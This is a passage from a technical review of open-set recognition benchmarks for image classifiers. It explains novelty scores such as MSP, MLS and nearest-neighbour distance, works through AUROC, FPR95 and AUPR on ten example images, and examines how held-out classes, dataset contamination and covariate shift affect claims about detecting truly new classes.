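# Open-set recognition benchmarks: how unknown classes are held out, and whether they test the detection of real novelty

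## The task, the scores and the measures

Open-set recognition (OSR) is a computer vision task in which a classifier must identify images of the classes it learned and flag images of anything else. An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled photographs, then assigns every later photograph to one of them, even if it shows something else. OSR is useful when a classifier may receive images of classes that were not in its training set. For example, people upload selfies to food-recognition apps, and wildlife cameras eventually photograph species that are not on the list.

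Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test images with known answers. Nearly all of these benchmarks simulate novelty by leaving classes that people already know out of training and then presenting them as new at test time. Whether a good score is evidence that a model can detect real novelty depends on easily overlooked details, such as what counts as new and which of several similarly named measures a paper reports.

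### Known, unknown and held-out classes

Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) is a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on open-set recognition among similar-looking classes, follows a common practice: it uses 100 of the species to train a classifier and holds out the other 100 for testing. The 100 training species are the known classes, or closed set. Any other class that appears at test time is an unknown class, and the unknown classes together form the open set. The 100 held-out classes are unknown only to the classifier, since ornithologists have names and field guides for all of them. For example, if the American crow is a training species and the fish crow, which looks almost the same, is held out, the fish crow is an unknown class.

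Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, define the task using a set C of known classes and a set U of classes that never occur in training. A closed-set test draws its images from C alone, and an open-set test draws them from both C and U. For each image, the model must return a probability for every class in C, assuming the image shows one of them, and a separate score for whether it does. The task therefore requires a model to tell known classes apart, such as species of gull, as well as to reject unknown ones, such as the fish crow.

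### New classes and new-looking images

Photographs can also differ from the training set without showing a new species. An American crow photographed at dusk or through a cheap lens looks unlike the crows in training and is still an American crow. This is covariate shift, in which the images look different but the classes stay the same. Semantic shift is a change in which classes are present, as when a fish crow is photographed with the same camera and in the same light as the training birds.

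*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines the two formally, with X for the image and C now standing for its label. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(C | X), the probability of each label given the image, does not. Semantic shift is the reverse. Holding P(X) fixed under semantic shift is an idealisation, because a change in which labels occur, such as the addition of a new species, also changes the distribution of images, as the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out. So a benchmark cannot change the class while keeping everything else exactly constant.

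Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the wider task of flagging inputs that differ from the training data in any way. Under a strict reading of that definition, it would flag both the crow at dusk and the fish crow, whereas OSR would flag only the fish crow. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) gives a practical case in which a model trained on daylight photographs receives night-time infrared images of the same animals and should still name them.

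In practice the two fields overlap. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, most work on OOD detection also aims to detect new classes, and much of the difference between the fields is a matter of custom. OSR researchers usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers treat a whole dataset as known and use other datasets as the unknowns. OSR researchers also discourage training on auxiliary data, meaning images of additional non-target classes used to teach a model what unknowns look like, while OOD researchers allow it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, think the two fields pursue essentially the same goal and that the separate names have done harm, because researchers compare methods only within their own branch.

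That seems right about the methods, but we still have to decide whether a detector should flag the crow at dusk, because that determines what counts as an error. In OSR, flagging it is a mistake, but in medical imaging, one of the exceptions Yang and colleagues discuss, a system may be right to refuse any image unlike those in its training data.

### Three things called novel

"Novel species" has at least three meanings, and Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Insect*, a benchmark built mostly from moth photographs, separate them.

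The mildest form of novelty is a species missing from the training list. Developers often train a classifier only on the species in a regional checklist, so a parrot that has escaped from an aviary is new to the classifier even though ornithologists already know the species.

Other species have a scientific name but no images to train on. The Catalogue of Life, a global checklist, includes over 2 million species. Chen and colleagues found that only 65% of them had any record in GBIF, a database that pools observations from platforms such as iNaturalist. A record doesn't have to include a photograph, so the share with usable images must be lower.

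Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 86% of species on land and 91% of those in the sea are undescribed, meaning that scientists have not yet formally named them. Very few of these species are birds, so results from the bird classifier are a poor guide to them. Among insects, over 80% of species are undescribed.

Benchmarks can test the first meaning directly, since the images exist and somebody has labelled them. Detection of undescribed species is much harder to test. Scoring a detector requires a fair number of test images and an expert's confirmation that each shows something outside the known classes, but an undescribed species has no name to search for and no reference photographs for comparison. Once specialists have gathered enough material to be sure a species is new, they tend to describe it, and it is then no longer undescribed. Chen and colleagues say that data on truly new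 species are very limited and that described species have to be used to simulate them. One of the few exceptions is *TerraIncognita* (2025), which includes field photographs of insects that are probably undescribed.

### From logits to a novelty score

Many detectors compute a number, called a post-hoc score, from the outputs or internal values of a trained classifier, with no further training. Readers mostly need to know three of these scores.

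For each image, the last layer of the network produces one raw number per known class, so the bird classifier produces 100. These numbers are the logits, z₁ to z₁₀₀. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀))

People usually read pₖ as the probability of species k. Because the hundred values must sum to one over the hundred known species, no share is left for "none of these", and a fish crow's probability has to go somewhere on the list. The hope is that it will spread out. That is the idea behind the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed:

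MSP(x) = the largest of p₁, …, p₁₀₀

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) suggests an unknown class, but the value alone is a bad guide to confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. MSP still separated noise from digits fairly well, because detection depends on how images rank against one another, and most real digits scored even higher than the noise.

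The maximum logit score (MLS) skips the softmax step:

MLS(x) = the largest of z₁, …, z₁₀₀

Suppose a three-class model gives one image logits of 10, 7 and 6, and another 4, 1 and 0. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which are identical here, so both images get an MSP of 0.94. Their MLS values are 10 and 4. Vaze and colleagues proposed MLS because unknown images tend to produce weaker activations overall, and softmax removes much of that information. Keeping it helps on some benchmarks but not others.

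The nearest-neighbour score ignores the logits and looks one layer earlier, at the list of numbers f(x) by which the network represents the image. Divide that list by its length to get u(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖, do the same for every training image xᵢ, and take the shortest distance:

D(x) = the smallest value of ‖u(x) − u(xᵢ)‖ over all training images xᵢ

A large distance suggests an unknown class. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use this version in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They adapted it from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* by Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), who measure the distance to the k-th nearest training image (the 50th in one of their experiments), so a single odd training image matters less. Sun and colleagues consider the division by length a key to making the method work. The division also discards the overall strength of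 the activations, which MLS is meant to keep, so the two scores can disagree about the same bird.

MSP and MLS tend to be high for familiar images, while D tends to be high for unfamiliar ones. Using 1 − MSP or −MLS as the novelty score reverses the first two, so they can be compared with D. The detector flags an image when its novelty score reaches some threshold.

### Ten images worked by hand

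No threshold cleanly separates inputs of known classes from inputs of unknown ones. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give the example of a handwritten-digit classifier that is shown pictures of clothing. It assigns very low uncertainty to some of the clothing and high uncertainty to some of the digits. The measures below summarise such an overlap in different ways.

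Here are ten invented test images for the bird classifier, four of unknown species and six of known ones, in order of novelty score (1 − MSP). In each row, the columns on the right show the results if the threshold is set there, so that the detector flags that image and every image above it.

| Novelty score | True status | Unknown images caught | Known images wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
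| 0.95 | unknown | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 1/1 |
| 0.85 | known (American crow at dusk) | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | unknown | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | unknown | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3/4 |
| 0.50 | known | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 3/5 |
| 0.40 | known | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 3/6 |
| 0.30 | unknown (fish crow) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4/7 |
| 0.20 | known | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 4/8 |
| 0.10 | known | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 4/9 |
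| 0.05 | known | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4/10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unknown image gets a higher novelty score than a random known one. The curve plots the share of unknowns caught against the share of knowns wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. Four unknowns and six knowns make 24 pairs. The unknown at 0.95 scores higher than all six knowns, those at 0.75 and 0.60 score higher than five each, and the fish crow scores higher than three. The unknown therefore has the higher score in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 79%, compared with 50% for guessing.

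AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but less so for running one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, fixes a threshold. It is the share of known images wrongly flagged as unknown when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones. With only four unknown images, the detector must catch all four to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.30 to include the fish crow. Three of the six known birds are then wrongly flagged, and FPR95 is 50%. That result is determined by one hard unknown image. Real test sets are larger, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the unknown images that look most familiar.

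Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unknown. At the same threshold it is 4 out of 7, or 57%. Recall is the share of unknown images that are flagged, here 100%. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines the two over all thresholds. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each row that adds an unknown image. Here those values are 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, which average 75%. Random guessing would score about 40%, because four in ten images are unknown.

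Unlike the other measures, AUPR depends on the ratio of known to unknown images in the test. If the test contained ten copies of every known image, making 60 knowns to four unknowns, AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same, but AUPR would fall from 75% to 38%. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended reporting AUPR alongside AUROC for this reason.

### Which class is positive

All these definitions treat "unknown" as the positive class, the one the detector is meant to find, and the sections that follow do too. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do the same. Others, such as *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), count known images as positive, though the next version of that benchmark switched to unknown images.

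The choice doesn't affect AUROC as long as the scores change sign too, but it does affect the other measures. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known images, and report the share of unknown images that it also accepts. On the ten birds, the detector has to accept all six knowns, including the crow at dusk, which scores 0.85. It then also accepts three of the four unknowns, so this "FPR95" is 75%, whereas the earlier one was 50%. AUPR with known images as positive is 88%, up from 75%.

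Some papers mix the conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, treats unknown images as positive but then measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of known data is correctly classified. Taken literally, that rate would always be 5%, so the reported figure is presumably the share of unknown images mistaken for known ones.

An advantage of the reversed FPR95 is that its threshold depends only on known images, which the operator of a wildlife camera has. A threshold that catches 95% of unknowns requires a labelled sample of unknowns, which is usually unavailable outside a benchmark.

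### When a held-out test supports a claim about novelty

Suppose the bird classifier reaches an AUROC of 90% on its 100 held-out species. This result supports the claim that it would notice a new species only if the held-out species resemble future unknowns in their similarity to the known classes, their image source, their frequency and their absence from all training data. The same condition applies to any held-out test used to support a claim about real novelty.

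Closeness is on the list because of cases like the fish crow. Classifiers tend to mistake a new class for a training class that it closely resembles, and to do so with high confidence. Lang and colleagues call this a "familiarity trap". *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in insects, where the features of an unknown species may lie right beside the boundary of one particular known species, unlike those of generic OOD images. A high score on held-out ostriches and penguins would therefore not be evidence that a model can detect an unknown crow.

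Image source matters because a detector can score well by detecting a change in camera rather than a new class. When researchers test an ImageNet classifier on pictures from Places, a dataset of scenes, the classes and the look of the images change together, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the score doesn't show which change the detector picked up. Yang and colleagues report the complaint that early OOD benchmarks rewarded the detection of superficial differences between datasets. Image differences can also cause false alarms. If the field camera makes every bird look odd, the detector will flag known species as unknown, an error that tests on clean photographs would miss.

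The frequency of unknown classes is easy to overlook because AUROC does not depend on it. Half the species in the CUB split are held out, but new species may be a tiny fraction of what a camera records at a monitoring station. Precision there would then be far lower than on the benchmark.

"Absence from all training data" is the strictest of the four conditions, because it includes data that the benchmark's makers did not choose. Researchers with small datasets usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains some of the same birds. Vaze and colleagues therefore pretrained on scenes from Places. Zhang and colleagues found that the auxiliary training images in the first OpenOOD shared categories with the test unknowns, which turned novelty detection into ordinary supervised classification. They also criticise papers that tuned a method's settings on the unknown images used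 to test it. Outsiders can hardly check the condition for models trained on the open web. A held-out bird that was correctly labelled in the pretraining set is a poor substitute for an undescribed species, which has no photographs filed under its own name.

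## Random class splits and unknowns taken from other datasets

The easiest way to get unknown images is to take them from an existing labelled dataset. The two oldest benchmark designs do this, either by randomly splitting one dataset's classes into known and unknown or by taking the unknowns from another dataset. Papers published in 2025 still use them.

### Dividing one dataset at random

CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. In the standard open-set test, researchers draw six classes at random, train a classifier on those and keep the other four as unknowns. They do the same with the ten digits of MNIST (handwriting) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Vaze and colleagues describe three more standard tests. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the classifier learns four CIFAR-10 classes, and the unknowns are 10 or 50 classes from CIFAR-100,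 a related dataset with 100 classes. In the hardest test, the classifier learns 20 classes of TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and the other 180 are unknown. An easy split can raise the score, so researchers usually average over five splits.

The known and unknown images in a random split come from the same collection, so a detector can't succeed by noticing a different camera. Zhang and colleagues accept this but object that splitting a small dataset leaves few known and few unknown classes, which makes the test less like real use.

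Scores on these tests also depend heavily on how well the classifier is trained. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 across the standard tests between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones. When they trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied versions of the images, and scored it with MLS, it beat the best published results on four of the six tests. Many earlier papers reported large gains over the MSP baseline, but part of those gains probably came from comparing a new method with a poorly trained classifier.

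### What openness counts

Researchers often describe the difficulty of a split by its openness, a number that Scheirer and colleagues introduced when they formalised the task in the early 2010s. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) gives the formula:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the model has to recognise, normally the same as the training classes. The testing classes are all the known and unknown classes in the test. The CIFAR-10 split has 6 training classes, 6 target classes and 10 testing classes, so its openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 13.4%. Openness would be zero if there were no unknown classes. *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) treats openness as the difficulty of the task and lists 33.3% for CIFAR+10, 57.4% for TinyImageNet and 62.9% for CIFAR+50.

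The formula does not account for what the classes are. All 210 ways to choose four unknown classes out of ten have an openness of 13.4%. One split holds out the four vehicles and trains on the six animals. Another holds out dog, deer, truck and ship, and trains on cat, horse, automobile, airplane, bird and frog. Detecting unknowns should be much easier in the first split, because a truck is easier to tell from a frog than a dog is from a cat.

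CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 show that the number of unknown classes can matter little. In both, the known classes are vehicles and the unknown classes are animals. Openness nearly doubles from CIFAR+10 to CIFAR+50, yet Vaze and colleagues left CIFAR+10 out of a plot because its points almost coincided with those for CIFAR+50. The results are similar because the AUROC for a pool of unknown classes is the average of the AUROCs for the individual classes, weighted by their numbers of images, and adding forty animals from the same list leaves that average roughly unchanged.

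Openness can seem to matter more under a different measure. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) describes an experiment with 15 known CIFAR-100 classes and between 15 and 85 unknown ones, which raises openness from 18% to 49%. It measured accuracy over 16 answers (the 15 known classes plus "unknown"), and an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell rapidly as openness rose. But CIFAR-100 has the same number of test images for each class, so the share of unknown images in the test also rose, from 50% to 85%. A classifier that misses many unknowns would therefore lose accuracy even if the unknown classes were no harder to detect. A survey, *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), adjusted the original openness formula, but its version is still an estimate based on class counts.

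The averaging also hides which unknowns a detector can find. A detector with an AUROC of 99% on two held-out classes and 75% on two others that resemble known classes gets a benchmark score of 87%. If the unknowns in actual use all resemble known classes, 75% is the relevant figure, but a random split doesn't weight those classes more heavily. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* that the classes in these small datasets usually look so different from one another that the tests are closer to general OOD detection than to open-set recognition.

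### One dataset known, another unknown

Taking unknowns from a second dataset solves the problem of scale. A researcher can train on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the usual version of ImageNet, and test on photographs of textures, scenes or plants. OpenOOD, the benchmark suite that Zhang and colleagues maintain, standardises this practice. For an ImageNet classifier, it divides the unknown datasets into two groups:

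- The "far" group consists of iNaturalist images, Textures, and OpenImage-O, a selection from the Open Images collection.
- The "near" group consists of NINCO, a hand-checked set discussed below, and SSB-hard, whose classes Vaze and colleagues chose for their similarity to known ones.

For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues grouped the unknowns by content, with digits and textures as far unknowns and other everyday objects as near ones. ImageNet is too varied for that, so they grouped its unknowns by how well detectors performed on them. "Near" therefore roughly means "hard to detect" in the ImageNet tests, and it is no surprise that near unknowns are harder to detect there.

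With ResNet-50, a widely used network, MSP reaches an AUROC of 85.2% on the far group and 76.0% on the near group. ASH, which trims the network's internal activations before computing a score, reaches 95.7% and 78.2%, a gain over MSP of more than ten points on far unknowns but only about two on near ones. The nearest-neighbour score is five points better than MSP on the far group and five points worse on the near group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far datasets.

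Auxiliary training data can inflate a detector's score in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with outlier exposure, which uses such data, and its AUROC on near unknowns was 88.3%, compared with 80.3% for MSP. The auxiliary images and one of the two near test sets both came from ImageNet. Their classes didn't overlap, but Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the similarity between the two sets of images. On far unknowns, which looked quite different, several methods that used no auxiliary data did better than outlier exposure.

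They also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which adds unusual-looking images of known classes to the known side. These include blurred or noisy images, images in other artistic styles, and images from a later re-collection of ImageNet. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on near unknowns. MSP with the standard network fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A detector that had learned to recognise new classes would have lost much less.

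### A new class or a new look

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to measure how much of the reported progress came from covariate shift. They needed unknown images that looked like ImageNet photographs, so they took them from ImageNet-21K, the collection of roughly 21,000 classes that ImageNet-1K comes from. The classes in ImageNet-21K are nodes in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific.

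They first removed the 1,000 known classes and everything above or below them in WordNet. "Frozen dessert", for instance, sits above the known class "ice cream", so its pictures may show ice cream. They also removed all living things, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, a known class, but WordNet does not link the two. They dropped classes that a network might reasonably treat as new examples of a broad category it had learned. They spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and six hours reviewing the images, which left 31,807 images from 637 classes.

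The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of some popular detectors. The OpenOOD columns are Zhang and colleagues' results for one ResNet-50. The other columns are Yang and colleagues' averages over 13 networks, and they used a variant of ASH. ViM, ReAct and ASH all use the network's internal activations.

| Detector | OpenOOD, far | OpenOOD, near | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against sketches of known classes |
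|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.2 | 76.0 | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| MLS | 89.6 | 76.5 | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.2 | 71.1 | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |
| ViM | 92.7 | 72.1 | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ReAct | 93.7 | 77.4 | 82.7 | 63.4 | 36.9 |
| ASH | 95.7 | 78.2 | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD both advantages disappear, and Yang and colleagues found that none of the nine detectors they tested beat MSP by as much as one point.

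In the last column, the known images are sketches of known classes and the unknown images are photographs of unknown classes. Every detector scores below 50%, which means that each tends to rate a sketch of a known class as more novel than a photograph of an unknown one. The nearest-neighbour score makes this error in about three out of four pairs. MSP, the oldest and simplest of the detectors, is the least affected.

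To test whether greater distance from the training images could explain results like those for the sketches, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of known classes. They used a separate network to measure how far each image lay from its nearest ImageNet neighbour, then compared groups of images at similar distances. ViM, ReAct and a third detector still responded more strongly to the renditions than to the new classes. They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier remained 98% confident, but the photograph's ViM score, which had been higher than those of 99% of the unknown images, fell until it was higher than those of only 62%.

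A network with random weights has not learned any classes, so any detector built on it should score about 50%. Several detectors nevertheless flagged blurred images as unknown and accepted noisy ones as known. On ImageNet-OOD, the same detectors scored near 50%, which is good evidence that the dataset has few superficial cues such as blur or noise.

MLS and MSP rank the unknown images in ImageNet-OOD almost identically. MLS has a small advantage because it rates misidentified images from known classes as more familiar than MSP does. This raises AUROC, since the images do belong to known classes, but it does not help detect new classes.

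ImageNet-OOD excludes all living things, so a detector's score on its classes, such as capacitors and fried eggs, is weak evidence of whether the detector would flag a new species, such as the fish crow.

### Unknown images that show known classes

A more basic problem with borrowed datasets is that some of their "unknown" images show known classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) drew 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet and looked for objects from the 1,000 known classes. They excluded unclear images from the count.

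| Source of the "unknown" images | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (from iNaturalist) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| C-OOD (from ImageNet-21K) | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 classes from an older ImageNet challenge | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

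Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In categorical contamination, the unknown class is itself a known class or part of one, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In incidental contamination, the class is a valid unknown but a known object also appears in the image, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in the Textures class "striped". Checking the labels would catch many categorical errors, but finding the incidental ones requires looking at the images.

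These errors make detectors look worse than they are. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the reversed version of FPR95, here called the miss rate, which is the share of unknown images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. In Species, 57% of the images show known classes. A perfect detector that treats those images like any other known ones will accept 95% of them, so its miss rate will be 54% even though it rejects every true unknown. Its AUROC will be about 71.5%, because it ranks every true unknown correctly against the known images but ranks the rest correctly only half the time.

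The errors also penalise better classifiers. One of the paper's examples is a picture of an empty desert road with a pole at the side, and "pole" is a known class. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, recognises the pole with high confidence, and the benchmark counts this as a failure. The weaker ResNet-50 doesn't recognise anything, so its confidence is low and the benchmark credits it with detecting an unknown.

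When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the miss rate of MSP with a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points. For the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image lies from the known classes in the network's internal representation, it fell by 33.2 points. The cleaning therefore also changed the gap between the two methods. Contamination lowers measured performance and covariate shift tends to raise it, but we can't expect the two to cancel out, because the size of each effect depends on the dataset and the detector.

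Their replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The three authors looked at every image, with a network's top five predictions on screen to help them remember the 1,000 known classes, and dropped any image that was doubtful. For instance, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because the ImageNet class has both "orangutan" and the Latin name of the Bornean species among its keywords.

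NINCO also allows results to be reported for each class separately, and these vary widely. The best detector in the study missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, usually because the network classified them as sea lions. It missed 91% of cat-faced spiders, 84% of donuts (which it confused with bagels) and 73% of chicken quesadillas. The fur seals are hard for people too, but the images contain enough information to identify them, since a network trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, classified them correctly 92% of the time.

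The best detectors on NINCO used networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes some of the "unknown" classes as labelled categories. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining helped more with those classes than with the others and found no substantial difference, which suggests that the overlap did not inflate the NINCO results much.

Some of the best detectors on NINCO failed on trivial inputs. The Mahalanobis score with one modern network accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey test image as a known class. A camera with a covered lens would produce such images.

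### Difficulty that depends on the model

ImageNet-O, an early attempt at a harder test, consists of images selected because ResNet-50 confidently mistook them for known classes. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 classifiers on it, and ResNet-50 did worst. The images had been chosen to match ResNet-50's weaknesses, which other networks shared only in part.

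Galil and colleagues therefore build a separate set of tests for each model. They begin with ImageNet-21K classes, remove those that overlap with known ones, and take 200 images per remaining class. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the model on 150 images of each unknown class and average its confidence. A high average means the class is hard to detect, and this is the class's severity score.
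2. Sort all the unknown classes by severity.
3. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, so that each position gives a group of similarly hard classes.
4. Pick eleven groups, from the easiest (level 0) through the median (level 5) to the hardest (level 10), and test the model on the 50 remaining images of each class.

Step 4 uses separate images so that the researchers don't choose and test on the same photographs. All 525 models got worse as the level rose, and at level 10 they performed close to chance. More accurate classifiers generally detected unknowns better, but the rank correlation of 0.65 was weaker than on the small random splits.

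Most unknown classes were at each difficulty level for at least one model, so difficulty depends largely on the combination of model and class. A few classes were hard for nearly every model. For example, the viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch, a known class, except for a black line across its hindwing. All 525 models classified more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

The choice of score can also depend on the difficulty level. ODIN, a modified version of MSP, improved the best model's AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10, but it made some other models worse. Replacing MSP with MLS harmed most models but greatly helped a few, including the best one. A single average over all unknown classes would hide such differences.

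I would be careful with level 10, though.

 

Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in 38.2% of their sample from this test set (C-OOD above). Classes whose pictures contain known objects will get confident predictions, so sorting by confidence probably concentrates them at the hardest level. Some of the near-chance performance there may therefore come from models correctly recognizing known objects.

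### Deliberate splits within ImageNet

Another remedy is to use a single dataset but choose the split deliberately. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) introduced three such splits, each of which uses WordNet to choose known classes, unknown classes and a group of auxiliary classes for training. Bisgin and colleagues used these splits for a large comparison.

- In P1, the known classes are breeds of dog, and the unknown ones are distant things such as vehicles, devices and food. The auxiliary classes are other four-legged animals.
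- In P2, the known and auxiliary classes are both hunting dogs, and the unknown ones are other four-legged animals.
- In P3, all three groups come from the same broad categories, so known and unknown classes are similar.

Bisgin and colleagues combined three ways of training a ResNet-50 with five ways of scoring it, for 15 detectors per split. With ordinary training, MSP had an AUROC of 88.1% on P1, 77.3% on P2 and 80.1% on P3. P2 had the lowest AUROC although it was meant to be of medium difficulty, so distance in WordNet predicted difficulty only roughly. MLS improved on MSP by almost nine points on P1 but by less than four on P3.

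Even that smaller gain is doubtful. Bisgin and colleagues argue against AUROC because it ignores whether the classifier names the known images correctly. They prefer to fix the share of unknown images that the detector wrongly accepts, then measure the share of known images that it both accepts and names correctly. With 10% of unknowns accepted on P3, MSP accepts and correctly names 54.0% of known images and MLS 51.9%, even though MLS has the higher AUROC. They judged that none of the 15 detectors offered a reasonable improvement over MSP when known and unknown classes were similar.

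The results for the auxiliary classes are the clearest warning against testing on unknown classes used in training. One method trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for auxiliary images. On P3, this raised the AUROC of MSP from 73.6% to 91.2% for new photographs of the *auxiliary* classes, but only from 80.1% to 83.4% for classes absent from training. Using the auxiliary classes as test unknowns would have made the improvement look more than five times as large as it really was.

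Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached a related result with ImageNet and Places365. They assigned classes to the known or unknown side by their similarity in meaning to the training set, which they measured in several ways. How well a detector seemed to work depended on which measure they used.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

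Papers from 2025 still use the old tests. *Informed Mixing* (2025) reports results on six standard splits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the cleaner NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, but it also uses ImageNet-O, even though that dataset is contaminated and biased against ResNet-50.

Training the model on the supposedly unknown class can ruin a split. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports this mistake in a check of a detector on scanned documents, where memos were meant to be the unknown class. The detector correctly rated memos as familiar, but the test counted this as an error, and the AUROC was 32.6%, far worse than guessing. Retraining the model without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

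Balachandran turned this into a test for other benchmarks. The test flags a class if a simple classifier can separate it almost perfectly when given the labels, but ordinary detectors miss it. In a trial, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberately spoiled splits and raised one false alarm on 32 clean ones. Among 24 standard pairs of known and unknown datasets, it flagged only the pair with CIFAR-100 as known and CIFAR-10 as unknown, which Balachandran considers hard rather than faulty. This result is compatible with the contamination in Places or Species, because the test is designed to detect trained classes in the unknown set, not stray known objects in the pictures.

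The same paper discusses work by Ascarate and colleagues (2026), who found that a split can become ill-posed when the network's internal representation mixes the held-out class with the known ones, in which case scores collapse or even reverse. They showed this on CIFAR-10 and other datasets.

The newest audit, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), looks for unknown classes in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which nearly every ImageNet test uses as its known images. It started with the 2,597 images to which a recent relabelling had assigned none of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image using reverse image search, a language model's description and pictures of similar known classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They confirmed 655 images as unknown, from 522 classes, and gave each a specific name. For example, one image labelled "electric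 ray" showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Another 962 images showed a known class, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

Even careful people found it difficult to tell whether an image contained a known class. The earlier relabelling had marked 474 images as definitely outside the 1,000 classes, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found a known class in 197 of them.

The 655 images are very hard to detect as unknown. Every combination of classifier and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried had a miss rate of at least 51%, and leading supervised methods had a miss rate 3.8 times as high as on NINCO. Because the images come from ImageNet itself, a detector is unlikely to succeed by picking up differences in camera or style. But they are an unusual sample of unknowns, because each was included only after somebody had mistaken it for a known class, and more than half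 show a close relative of their originally labeled class. ImageNet's training images were collected the same way and presumably contain similar mistakes, so a network may have learned from mislabeled examples to classify Denison barbs as electric rays.

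## The Semantic Shift Benchmark: unknown classes graded by similarity

A random split averages results on close and distant unknowns into one score. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which Vaze and colleagues introduced in 2021, grades unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones and scores each grade separately. It has four tests, on birds, cars, aircraft and ImageNet.

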